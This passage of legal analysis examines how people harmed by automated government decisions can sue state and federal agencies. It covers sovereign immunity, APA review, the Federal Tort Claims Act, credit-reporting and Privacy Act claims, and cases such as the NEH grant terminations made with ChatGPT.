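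### State laws on government AI

A state could also consent to suits in a law about its own use of AI. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023) requires an inventory of state agencies' AI systems and checks for unlawful discrimination, but creates no right to sue. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids government bodies from using AI for social scoring and requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The attorney general enforces the Act, which expressly rules out private suits.

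Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk scores lets a defendant inspect the data and calculations behind his own score, and the software's maker cannot withhold them as trade secrets. But he uses this right within his criminal case, and it does not entitle him to damages.

If a statute says nothing about suits, a claim for damages will usually fail, because courts expect a legislature to waive immunity clearly. A person might still ask a state court to stop an agency from running a system it adopted in violation of the statute, as Ledgerwood did under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Texas ban would probably prevent a suit under that Act.

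### Suits in another state's courts

A person cannot avoid a state's strict immunity rules by suing it in another state's courts. Gilbert Hyatt, an inventor who said he had moved from California to Nevada, sued California's tax agency in Nevada's courts over its conduct during an audit. A jury awarded him $389 million. Courts reduced the award to $100,000 on appeal, because Nevada capped its own agencies' liability at $50,000 per tort and had to give California the same protection.

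In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that states are also immune from private suits in each other's courts unless they consent. Writing for the majority, Justice Clarence Thomas relied on the Constitution's structure, as Kennedy had in *Alden*, and overruled *Nevada v. Hall* (1979). In *Hall*, two Californians injured by a Nevada state car had won $1.15 million in California, although Nevada law limited such claims to $25,000.

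The decision matters for automated systems because they can affect people who have long since left the state. A former Michigan worker now living in Ohio must bring her MiDAS claim in Michigan and meet Michigan's deadline. A body that is not an arm of the state, such as New Jersey Transit, does not have this protection.

### The claimant in Michigan and in Arkansas

The claimant's prospects against the state itself differ sharply between the two states.

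| What she wants | Michigan | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| $400 a week from now on | A court can order it | A court can order it if she shows a valid due process claim |
| The $8,000 in missed payments | Through a benefits appeal, or as damages if that is inadequate | Claims Commission |
| The $1,500 tax refund | Same | Perhaps an illegal-exaction suit, otherwise the Claims Commission |
| Compensation for the eviction | Damages under *Bauserman* | Claims Commission |

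Arkansas could oppose the refund by arguing that it had legal authority to collect overpaid benefits but made a mistake about her. That would make her case weaker than Mercer's, since he said the law never allowed his fee.

In Michigan, she has about six weeks left to file over the loss of her payments, which stopped twenty weeks ago. In New York, she would already have missed the usual 90-day deadline for a tort claim and would need a court's permission to file late.

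She can seek the injunction against the director in federal court, but she should file her damages claim in the state's Court of Claims at the same time rather than wait for the result of the federal case. Federal law normally extends the deadline for a state-law claim while it is pending in federal court, but in Raygor v. Regents of the University of Minnesota (2002), the Supreme Court held that the extension does not apply to a claim against a state that has not consented to be sued there. If she includes her claim against the state in a federal complaint, the judge may dismiss it after the state deadline has passed.

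## Court orders against federal agencies

If a federal agency, rather than a state, stopped the claimant's $400 a week, she could name the agency itself as the defendant. She would not need the fiction of Ex parte Young, because Congress has consented to suits for court orders against federal agencies. She might also recover the $8,000 in missed payments, which Edelman prevents a federal court from ordering a state to pay.

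### The consent in the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Before 1976, people who wanted a court order against an agency usually had to sue an official and argue that the official had exceeded the powers Congress granted or had violated the Constitution. *Public Law 94-574* (1976) largely removed the need for that argument by amending section 702 of the APA (5 U.S.C. § 702). A federal court may no longer dismiss a suit over official conduct on the ground that the suit is against the United States, as long as the plaintiff seeks "relief other than money damages".

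The consent does not apply if another statute that allows suits against the government expressly or impliedly forbids the relief the plaintiff wants.

Section 704 also requires that the plaintiff challenge a final agency action and have no other adequate remedy in court. These requirements limit the APA's cause of action, while the exception in section 702 limits the waiver of immunity. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, relied on that difference in Trudeau v. Federal Trade Commission (2006) when it held that section 702 also waives immunity for claims that do not arise under the APA, such as constitutional claims, whether or not the agency's action was final.

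An APA suit is available only when no other remedy exists, so people challenging decisions about many benefits must use other procedures instead. A Social Security claimant must normally finish the agency's own appeals and then sue within 60 days under the Social Security Act. Veterans' benefits cases go to a specialised court.

Courts give some leniency to people challenging rules that an agency kept hidden. In Bowen v. City of New York (1986), the Social Security Administration had secretly presumed that many people with severe mental illness could work. The Supreme Court let people sue even if they had missed the 60-day deadline or had not finished their appeals, because they could not have known about the policy. An undisclosed threshold in a scoring system raises much the same problem.

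A plaintiff who satisfies these conditions can challenge the decision itself as well as the procedure. Under the APA, a court can set aside an arbitrary decision, so the agency must show that it looked at the relevant data and had a satisfactory explanation. An agency that relies on a score it cannot explain may therefore lose even if its procedure satisfies due process.

### Whether the action is the system, the score or the letter

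Under Bennett v. Spear (1997), an agency action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. If an agency uses a model's score to end a person's payments, that person could try to challenge the decision to use the model, the score itself, or the letter ending the payments.

The letter is the safest action to challenge because, in it, the agency tells the recipient that it has decided and that she will lose money. If the program stops the payment without a letter, the stoppage should count instead, since the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of agency action includes the denial of relief.

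A score that a caseworker then considers is probably not a final action. In Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), the Court refused APA review of a census report that the Commerce Secretary had sent to the President, because the report was closer to a tentative recommendation than a binding decision. But section 704 lets a court review preliminary steps when it reviews the final action, so the claimant can challenge the score when she sues over the letter. If any score above 80 automatically stops payment, no later decision follows, and the score and the cut-off are effectively the same action.

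A challenge to the deployment could help everyone the system affects, but it is harder to bring. In Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation (1990), an environmental group challenged how a federal agency managed a whole set of decisions about public land, and the Court held that the group had to challenge particular actions. A plaintiff who complains about "the agency's use of AI" would have the same problem. She would do better to challenge a specific rule that determines what happens to people, such as the threshold of 80.

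She might also argue that the agency should have invited public comment before adopting the threshold, much as Bradley Ledgerwood argued under Arkansas law. But the federal Act exempts rules about benefits from that requirement, so she would need another statute or a regulation that required public comment.

A claimant who successfully challenges the threshold an agency used to cut off her payments may still not get them back. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), Justice Amy Coney Barrett treated an agency's internal guidance and the decisions made under it as separate actions. She reasoned that a court can cancel guidance without necessarily undoing the earlier decisions, and she doubted that the guidance was final agency action. On that reasoning, a claimant should challenge both the threshold and the decision to cut off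 her payments.

### Back payments under Bowen v. Massachusetts

The federal health department refused to reimburse Massachusetts for the federal share of services the state had paid for under Medicaid. The state sued in an ordinary federal court. The department argued that the suit sought "money damages", which section 702 does not allow, and that the suit belonged in the court that hears money claims against the United States.

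In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. They reasoned that Massachusetts was asking for what the Medicaid statute promised, rather than for compensation. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the state was enforcing a statutory mandate, "which happens to be one for the payment of money".

Justice Scalia, dissenting, agreed that damages differ from specific relief, which prevents or undoes a loss, for example by returning the plaintiff's property. But he thought an order to pay an overdue sum is damages, because it compensates the plaintiff for not having been paid on time. His view is closer to the rule for states in Edelman.

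The claimant may therefore be able to recover her $8,000 from a federal agency. She must show that the statute entitled her to the benefit during those twenty weeks, because Bowen does not cover someone who was never eligible, even if she received no hearing. A court may also cancel the cut-off and send the case back to the agency to calculate what it owes.

In reply, the government could cite Maine Community Health Options v. United States (2020), in which health insurers sought money that a statute had promised them for past losses. The Court held that they could sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, and distinguished Bowen partly because the insurers wanted only fixed, overdue sums. The $8,000 looks similar, but the claimant also wants her weekly payments restarted, so her case is closer to Bowen than theirs was. If a judge disagreed, the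 claimant could probably stay in federal district court anyway, because district courts may also hear many such claims for up to $10,000.

| What she wants | From a state, in federal court | From a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| $400 a week from now on | Order against the director, less certain in the First and Eighth Circuits | Order against the agency |
| The $8,000 in missed payments | No | Yes, if the statute entitled her to them |
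| The $1,500 tax refund | Probably not | Probably, if she did not owe the debt |
| Compensation for the eviction | No | Not under the APA |

The answers for a federal agency depend on her using the correct route. For Social Security, she must go through the agency's appeals and then sue under the program's own review statute. Federal tax law bars a suit to review the Treasury's decision to divert her tax refund, so she has to sue the benefits agency that received the money, which the law allows. No benefits statute covers the eviction, so compensation for it would be damages, and she would need a different consent to suit, such as the one for tort claims.

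### Contracts and the 2025 grant orders

The Tucker Act lets people sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for money owed under a contract or under certain statutes and constitutional provisions. Courts treat that route as exclusive for contract claims above $10,000, so under section 702's exception, the Act impliedly forbids an APA order that enforces the contract.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court applied this limit to federal grants in Department of Education v. California. A district judge had ordered the government to keep paying grants it had terminated, and the Court suspended the order by five votes to four. It said the government was likely to show that the APA does not allow a court to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. It also repeated Bowen's point that a court may set aside an agency's action even if payments might follow.

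NIH v. APHA came four months later. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had written guidance against funding research on subjects such as diversity and gender identity, and had then terminated many grants. A district judge cancelled both the guidance and the terminations. The Supreme Court suspended the judge's ruling on the terminations but left the ruling on the guidance in force. Both votes were five to four, and only Justice Barrett was in the majority each time.

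Justice Gorsuch argued that an order cancelling the terminations was "in every meaningful sense" an order to pay the grants. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for four justices, answered that a court able to cancel the guidance could also cancel the resulting terminations. Gorsuch was realistic about what the researchers wanted, but his argument would also apply to Bowen, where cancelling the refusal led to payment. The two results are consistent only if the source of the obligation matters, since a statute promised Massachusetts the money while the researchers relied on grant agreements.

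Both orders were interim, but Gorsuch stressed that lower courts must still follow their reasoning. The orders should not affect the claimant much, because her benefit comes from a statute. They matter more to a researcher or charity whose grant an agency ends after software flags it. The Court of Federal Claims could award such a plaintiff money for breach of the agreement, but it generally cannot order the agency to stop using the software. A plaintiff who wants both remedies may need two lawsuits, and may have to bring them one after the other, because another statute bars that court from hearing a claim while a suit based on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere.

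### Foreign students' records

In spring 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated the records of many foreign students in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), the database it uses to track them. Students feared that they had lost their legal status and could be detained or deported. One suit in Georgia had 133 plaintiffs.

Government counsel said at a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025) that ICE ran students' names through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database, and passed the matches to the State Department. The State Department then asked ICE to terminate certain records, and ICE did so. The judge summarised the exchange as one email that listed people and another that said "get rid of them all". This was a bulk database search, and the evidence does not show that a predictive model or generative AI chose the students.

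An accurate search could still lead to a bad decision. In *Mashatti v. Lyons*, ICE terminated a student's record without warning him. The government said it had found a "verified match" to his 2022 arrest for driving while intoxicated, but acknowledged that the outcome of the charge was unknown at the time. The match, if correct, showed that police had arrested him, but not that he had committed a crime serious enough to end his student status.

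The government relied on a version of the section 702 exception, arguing that the Privacy Act, which allows some suits over federal records, provided the only remedy and so ruled out an APA suit. According to Midpage's *Doe v. Noem*, a summary of one student's case, the court rejected this argument and held that the APA's waiver applied. That seems right. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so on the government's reading, a statute that gave these students no remedy would also have barred their APA suit. The government could answer that Congress left other foreigners out deliberately, but the students were challenging ICE's authority to terminate the records, not asking an agency to correct a file.

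In another student's case, the government argued that changing a SEVIS record was not final agency action because it did not end anyone's immigration status. An agency can thus defend a change to a database by distinguishing it from a formal decision. But if a school or employer treats the entry as decisive, the student is harmed before any official letter arrives.

Several judges ordered temporary protection. A New Jersey court did so in a different case, also called *Doe v. Noem* (2025), where the students relied on the APA and due process. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia granted a student a preliminary injunction. While the suit that Midpage summarised was pending, the government adopted a policy that gave ICE wider discretion to terminate records.

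### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them after reviewing emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that showed how staff had used ChatGPT.

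Employees of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over. After searching grant descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal", Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cut among those that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He pasted in each short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

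ChatGPT's answers were often odd. It returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "no" for a reading program for veterans in West Texas. Fox copied its explanations into the spreadsheets he used to select grants for termination.

The decisions drew on staff ratings and keyword searches as well as ChatGPT. DOGE also cut some grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, even though nobody had marked them as DEI. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He objected that some of the explanations identified no DEI content, but Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. The termination letters carried his name, but DOGE staff sent them.

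McMahon rejected the government's argument that the suit was really about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. She began with the older rule, from Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp. (1949), that immunity does not bar suits against federal officers who act unconstitutionally or beyond their statutory powers. The government did not seriously dispute that the claims fit this rule. She then held that the Tucker Act did not apply, because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits in NEH's statute, and asked her to cancel the terminations rather than award money.

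She did not decide the APA claims. One group of plaintiffs conceded that the 2025 orders appeared to rule those claims out. It was also unclear whether DOGE was an "agency" under the APA. In other litigation, the government had described it as a body that only advises the President. If an office outside the APA runs the software, a plaintiff may have to rely on the older and narrower kind of suit against officers.

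McMahon held that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government could not escape liability by blaming ChatGPT because, once officials adopt AI-generated classifications, she wrote, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Judge Clay had made a similar point in Cahoo, writing that MiDAS did not create itself. The principle is easier to apply in the DOGE case because the plaintiffs did not have to show which official should pay damages.

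The case also shows why plaintiffs' access to internal documents matters. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned generative AI. McMahon ordered it to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more. The letters cited the President's agenda but did not explain how officials chose the grants, so no one could have learned about the prompt from a letter alone.

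The grantees could more easily sue as a group because the government had used one process for everyone. The government argued that a court would have to consider each grant separately. McMahon replied that it did not matter whether a DEI label was correct, because the label marked a grant for termination either way. She certified a class, which the trial judge in Cahoo had refused to do.

Her order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices but not to pay any grant immediately. That follows the distinction in Bowen, though an appeals court that accepted Gorsuch's practical view might see little difference between the two. The plaintiffs have a good answer, which is that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear their free speech and equal protection claims, so sending the case there would leave no court to hear them.

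The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. NEH has meanwhile begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

### White House guidance on high-impact AI

The "high-impact" label in the federal AI inventory comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. Agencies must also give people affected by these systems a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies can waive some of these requirements.

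The guidance governs how agencies manage their own work and does not give individuals a right to sue. The executive order behind it states that the order creates no enforceable rights. A claimant therefore cannot win merely by proving that the agency skipped a required test.

Courts may not hold an agency to its internal instructions. In Schweiker v. Hansen (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told Ann Hansen that she was not eligible for a benefit, and ignored a staff manual that said to encourage written applications. She lost benefits for earlier months because she had not applied in writing. The Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay them because the manual had no legal force.

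A plaintiff can still use the memorandum as evidence. If an agency classified a system as high-impact but used it without the required testing, a judge might find the resulting decision arbitrary under the APA. The plaintiff's case would be stronger if the agency had adopted the testing requirement as a binding regulation, because courts generally require agencies to follow their own regulations.

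## Money claims against the federal government

A court order against a federal agency cannot compensate the claimant for her eviction. To get compensation, she needs another statute in which Congress agreed to pay. The broadest such statute is the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, which lets people sue the United States over some torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that its employees commit at work. Narrower statutes cover false credit data and inaccurate government records.

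### A careless federal employee

The FTCA makes the United States liable for a "negligent or wrongful act or omission of any employee of the Government" within the scope of the job. Software is not an employee, so a claimant harmed by a wrong score has to show that an employee's carelessness caused it, such as an analyst typing in the wrong income limit. She does not have to sue the analyst, and the United States cannot claim qualified immunity, so her task is easier in this respect than that of the plaintiffs in Cahoo.

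The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) does not make the government liable for its contractors' negligence. In United States v. Orleans (1976), a child was hurt on an outing organized by a federally funded community agency. The Supreme Court held that the United States was not liable because it did not supervise the agency's day-to-day work. If a contractor's engineer wrote a faulty rule into government software, the claimant must sue the contractor or show that a federal employee was careless in accepting or using the software.

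A plaintiff suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act must also prove fault. In Laird v. Nelms (1972), a North Carolina couple said that sonic booms from military planes had damaged their property. They could not show that anyone had been negligent, so they relied on strict liability, the rule that people who carry out certain dangerous activities must pay for the harm even if they were careful. The Supreme Court held that the Act does not allow such claims. This seriously limits claims over machine learning errors, because a model can be wrong about someone even when its developers built and tested it carefully.

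### What a private person would owe

The United States is liable only if a private person in similar circumstances would be liable under the law of the state where the careless act occurred. In Indian Towing Co. v. United States (1955), a tug ran aground off Louisiana after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The plaintiffs alleged that staff had not properly checked the battery and the relay that controlled the light. The government argued that it was not liable because private people do not run lighthouses. The Court rejected that argument 5–4, because a private person who takes on a task that others rely on must do it with care.

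This rule is easy to apply to some automated errors. If a doctor at a federal veterans' hospital carelessly accepts a program's wrong dose, a court can apply the malpractice law it would apply to a private hospital. A stopped benefit is harder to compare to a private wrong. The nearest equivalent may be an insurer whose program stops a policyholder's payments, but the policyholder's claim would often be for breach of contract, which the FTCA does not cover. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and an agency that breaks a federal benefits law doesn't automatically commit a tort under state law.

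Social Security claimants face a further obstacle because the Social Security Act bars FTCA suits on claims that arise under its main programs. Courts may apply that bar to losses that follow from a denial of benefits.

### False statements

The FTCA also has thirteen exceptions, one of which keeps the government's immunity for torts including misrepresentation, libel and slander. If a federal agency falsely calls a woman a fraudster, she therefore cannot recover under the FTCA for the damage to her reputation.

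In United States v. Neustadt (1961), a couple paid too much for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal. The Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act's misrepresentation exception covers negligent misstatements as well as lies. A plaintiff cannot avoid the exception by calling the claim negligence, according to a 2016 ruling quoted by Alexi, a legal research company. So if an agency's chatbot wrongly tells a man that he isn't eligible for a benefit and he doesn't apply, he probably cannot recover damages.

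The claimant's case is stronger because she did not rely on anything false. In Jimenez-Nieves v. United States (1982), the Social Security Administration had mistakenly treated a man as dead and stopped payment on his checks. The First Circuit held that the misrepresentation exception did not bar his claim, because he knew he was alive and so had not been misled.

### The discretionary function exception

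The most important exception for automated systems protects the exercise of a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. It is meant to stop judges from second-guessing public policy through tort suits. The same subsection protects the government when an employee carefully carries out a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. If a regulation required an agency to average wages over a quarter, the method MiDAS used, the government would not be liable for the work of a programmer who carefully followed it.

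The Supreme Court developed a two-step test in Berkovitz v. United States (1988) and United States v. Gaubert (1991):

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a federal statute, regulation or policy "specifically prescribes" what to do, the exception does not apply.
2. If there was a choice, was it the kind of policy judgment that the exception protects?

In Gaubert, regulators had become closely involved in running a Texas savings bank. The bank's largest shareholder argued that day-to-day management was not policy. The Court held that even routine decisions are protected if they are "susceptible to policy analysis", whether or not the official actually weighed any policy. It gave careless driving on official business as an example of a choice that is not protected.

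No leading decision applies this test to an algorithm that scored or accused someone. But existing cases make it fairly clear how the test would apply to some of the decisions behind such a system.

The discretionary function exception almost certainly protects an agency's choice to automate decisions. Louisiana State University's *Discretionary Acts* describes United States v. Varig Airlines (1984), in which many passengers died after a fire on a plane. Federal aviation officials had certified that type of plane under a system of spot checks. The Court held that deciding how much to inspect, with limited staff, was a policy choice. An agency that lets software decide most cases and has staff review a sample could make the same argument.

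**Setting an error threshold.** An agency that stops payment at scores above 80 has weighed wrongful cut-offs against improper payments and staff time. That is a policy judgment, even if the agency made it badly. If officials chose 80 but an analyst typed 8, the mistake should fail the first step of the discretionary-function test, because the analyst had no authority to choose another number. If nobody chose a number and the agency kept the vendor's default, Gaubert still favors the government, because a court asks whether the decision could have involved policy.

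The plaintiff's argument is strongest if officials skipped a mandatory test. Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that federal officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The Court unanimously let the suit continue because officials had no discretion to skip that step.

The White House memorandum on high-impact AI might work the same way. It creates no right to sue, but the test covers "policy", and Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman note that such memoranda bind federal agencies. If an agency used a high-impact system without any of the required testing, the government would struggle to argue that it had a choice. If an official granted a waiver, or ran a poor test where the memorandum left the method open, the exception would probably apply. The plaintiff would also have to prove that a proper test would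 have caught the error.

Courts disagree about whether people can sue the government for ignoring a known fault. In Brown v. United States (1986), the families of lobstermen who died in a storm off Cape Cod blamed a federal weather buoy with a faulty wind sensor. The government knew about the fault but had neither repaired the sensor nor warned people who relied on its data. The First Circuit reversed a judgment for the families, treating the quality of the weather service as a matter of discretion. In Shivers v. United States (2021), according to Midpage's summary, a cellmate blinded a prisoner in one eye. The prisoner alleged that staff had known the cellmate was violent, but the Eleventh Circuit held that the discretionary function exception barred his claim.

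Other courts ask why the employee did nothing. In Coulthurst v. United States (2000), a cable snapped on a prison exercise machine and injured a prisoner. The Second Circuit held that the exception would not cover an inspector's laziness or carelessness. That is the better approach for a reported software fault. Leaving the fault in place was a policy choice if managers did so because repairs would have delayed payments to thousands of people, but not if nobody read the error reports. However, the agency has most of the evidence about the reason, and can easily describe neglect as a decision about priorities.

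Congress can remove the exception. The U.S. Code (2023) bars the government from using it against people harmed by contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. A similar clause for automated benefit decisions would let courts consider careless design choices, although plaintiffs would still have to base their claims on a tort under state law.

### Martin v. United States

The most recent major FTCA case arose from an FBI raid on the wrong house. In October 2017, agents looking for a suspected gang member broke into the home near Atlanta where Toi Cliatt and Curtrina Martin lived with Martin's seven-year-old son. The team's leader, Lawrence Guerra, said his personal GPS had sent him to the wrong address. Nobody could check this because he threw the device away soon afterwards. The team had also missed the street sign and the number on the mailbox.

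The FTCA normally bars claims for assault, false arrest and certain other intentional torts, but a 1974 proviso allows some of these claims over the conduct of federal law enforcement officers. The Eleventh Circuit had held that the proviso also overrode the discretionary function exception. It had also given the government a defense under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which no other circuit recognized, for acts that furthered federal policy and reasonably complied with federal law.

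In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Supremacy Clause gives the government no defense to suits under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and that the Act's law enforcement proviso does not override the discretionary function exception. A person wrongly arrested by federal agents after a false face-recognition match can still sue for false arrest, but must also overcome that exception. The decision changes little for people who lose benefits, because benefits staff are not law enforcement officers.

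The justices did not decide whether the exception protects wrong-house raids. Justice Gorsuch acknowledged that lower courts disagree about how it applies to careless and unconstitutional conduct. *Federal Tort Claims Act*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticizes the decision as extremely narrow. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, found it hard to see a policy judgment in using a personal GPS and failing to check the house number, according to Howe's *Supreme Court allows family's suit against government for "wrong house" raid to continue*. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) treats her view as a narrower reading of the exception than the Court had given before. I think Sotomayor was mostly applying Gaubert's second step, since following a GPS to the wrong house is much closer to careless driving than to regulating a bank.

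On 7 October 2026 an Eleventh Circuit panel ruled for the government again, this time under the discretionary function exception, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026). The panel let the family pursue Guerra personally, because a jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake. The judges followed the circuit's precedent but urged the full court to reconsider it. In late November the court was still deciding whether to reconsider, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Martin v. United States*.

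Other circuits can reach different results. A Fifth Circuit panel upheld the government's liability for the death of a kidnapping victim shot by an FBI agent, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Says Feds Liable For Hostage Death, But Cuts Award*. Harvey (2026), in *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception*, argues that courts too often presume that the exception protects law enforcement decisions. He would make the government prove that it applies, and would exclude operational staff without authority to make policy. Under that proposal, the exception would not cover an agent who trusted a false match, but it might cover the officials who adopted the software.

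A plaintiff whose constitutional rights the government violated can also argue that the discretionary function exception does not protect unconstitutional conduct. The Third Circuit held in Xi v. Haugen (2023) that officials never have discretion to violate the Constitution, but the Eleventh Circuit rejected that limit in Shivers. *Through Federal Accountability Looking Glass* (2025), an essay in the Cato Supreme Court Review, reports that the government itself told the Supreme Court in Martin that the exception "mirrors the doctrine of qualified immunity". If the two doctrines match, the exception should not cover a clearly established violation, such as ending a welfare payment without the notice and hearing that Goldberg requires.

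### Damages under the Constitution

Even a clear violation of due process does not by itself entitle anyone to damages from the United States. In FDIC v. Meyer (1994), John Meyer claimed that a federal agency had dismissed him without due process when it took over the failing savings bank where he worked. The Supreme Court agreed that Congress had waived the agency's immunity by passing a statute that let people sue it. Meyer still lost because he had no cause of action. The FTCA did not provide one, since it relies on state tort law, and the Court refused to create one against a federal agency.

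Section 1983 does not help either, because it covers people who act under state authority. In Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents (1971), the Court let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents who searched his home without a warrant. The claim against Guerra is similar enough to survive, but the Court has refused almost every extension of Bivens since 1980. In Egbert v. Boule (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border accused a Border Patrol agent of throwing him to the ground. The Court held that judges should not allow a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow it.

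The Court closed this route for benefits claims long before Egbert. In Schweiker v. Chilicky (1988), three people who had lost their disability benefits for months said that officials had violated due process. They later recovered the missed payments, but they also wanted damages for the hardship of living without them. The Court refused because Congress had designed an appeals system that did not include such damages. The claimant wants similar damages for her eviction and would almost certainly lose.

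### False credit data

Congress has consented more clearly to suits over credit reports. Reginald Kirtz said he had repaid a Department of Agriculture loan in 2018, but the department kept telling a credit bureau it was past due, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Supreme Court Holds Government Agencies Are Not Immune From FCRA Liability* (2024). The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who supplies such data to investigate when the bureau passes on a consumer's dispute. Kirtz alleged that the department did not investigate.

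Appeals courts had split three to two over whether people could sue federal agencies for violating the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2023), the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Congress had waived immunity clearly enough. The statute lets consumers sue any "person" who breaks its rules, and it expressly defines "person" to include any "government or governmental subdivision or agency", as Public Citizen's *Kirtz v. Trans Union; USDA v. Kirtz* explains. The Court ruled unanimously for Kirtz in February 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz*. It also rejected the argument that the Privacy Act's existing remedy ruled out these suits, because Congress may provide two remedies.

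A consumer can recover her actual losses if the agency was negligent. If it acted willfully, she can instead recover $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss. The claim is about the agency's investigation of her dispute, so she does not have to prove that the original error was careless. An agency may therefore be liable if it responds to a dispute by checking its record against the same computer system. In Johnson v. MBNA America Bank (2004), the Fourth Circuit upheld a verdict against a bank that had done little more than compare a woman's complaint with its computer file.

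But she has to send her dispute to the credit bureau. If she complains only to the agency, she generally cannot sue it for failing to investigate.

A clear waiver is enough to allow a damages suit against the federal government, but a state agency that makes the same mistake will generally escape one, even though the definition covers it too. Congress passed the credit-reporting statute under its commerce power, and under Seminole Tribe it cannot use that power to remove state immunity. Midpage's *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* notes that the Court in Kirtz cited Seminole Tribe for the difference between clear statutory language and the constitutional power to enforce it.

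States can remain immune even when a federal statute expressly allows suits against them. In College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid Postsecondary Education Expense Board (1999), a bank sued a Florida agency under such a statute for allegedly making false statements about its own college savings plan. The Court held by five votes to four that Florida was immune. It found that the statements had not taken any of the bank's property, so Congress could not rely on the Fourteenth Amendment to remove the state's immunity. A consumer with a false credit record could still sue a county, but she would face a similar problem suing a state, because Paul v. Davis (1976) held that damage to reputation alone does not violate due process.

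### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use to make decisions about people accurate enough to treat those people fairly. Citizens and permanent residents can sue if an agency fails to do so and makes an adverse decision as a result. To recover money, they must also prove that the agency acted intentionally or willfully, which courts treat as worse than gross negligence.

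The law distinguishes facts from judgments. If an agency cuts off a woman's benefits because its file wrongly says she earned $3,000 in May, the record is inaccurate. If the file is right but a model gives her a high risk score, the agency will reply that a score is an opinion. Courts generally do not let people use the Privacy Act to reargue a benefits decision, so she should first get the decision reversed through ordinary appeals.

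Amendments from 1988 are more useful against software because they cover computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to check eligibility for benefits or recover debts. An agency generally may not reduce or stop someone's benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person and given her time to respond. An agency that programs its system to stop payment immediately has broken a specific rule, which would be good evidence of willfulness and should also defeat the discretionary function exception in an FTCA suit.

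Under the Privacy Act, plaintiffs can recover only "actual damages", with a minimum of $1,000. In Doe v. Chao (2004), the Labor Department had disclosed a miner's Social Security number. He said the disclosure had distressed him but had no evidence of other harm. The Supreme Court held that he could not collect even the minimum.

Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper (2012) narrowed the remedy further. Investigators had compared the records of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security files and discovered that Stanmore Cooper had hidden his HIV diagnosis from aviation officials. He sued over the sharing of his records and sought compensation for distress. The Court ruled against him 5–3 because the term "actual damages" did not clearly waive immunity for anything except financial loss. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that distress is the main harm from many privacy violations. A false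 accusation of fraud can also cause severe distress without any financial loss that the person can prove.

### The refund and the eviction

The claimant should seek her $1,500 refund through an order against the agency that received the money. The FTCA is a poor alternative, partly because it excludes claims over tax collection, as OpenJurist's *28 USC 2680* shows. She could argue that a benefits debt is not a tax, but that would gain her little if the agency already has to return the money.

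The eviction is the loss that she most needs these statutes for, and none of them covers it reliably.

| Route | What she would have to show about the eviction |
|---|---|
| Federal Tort Claims Act | A federal employee's carelessness caused it, a private person would owe damages, and no exception applies |
| Constitutional claim | Probably no route, after Chilicky and Egbert |
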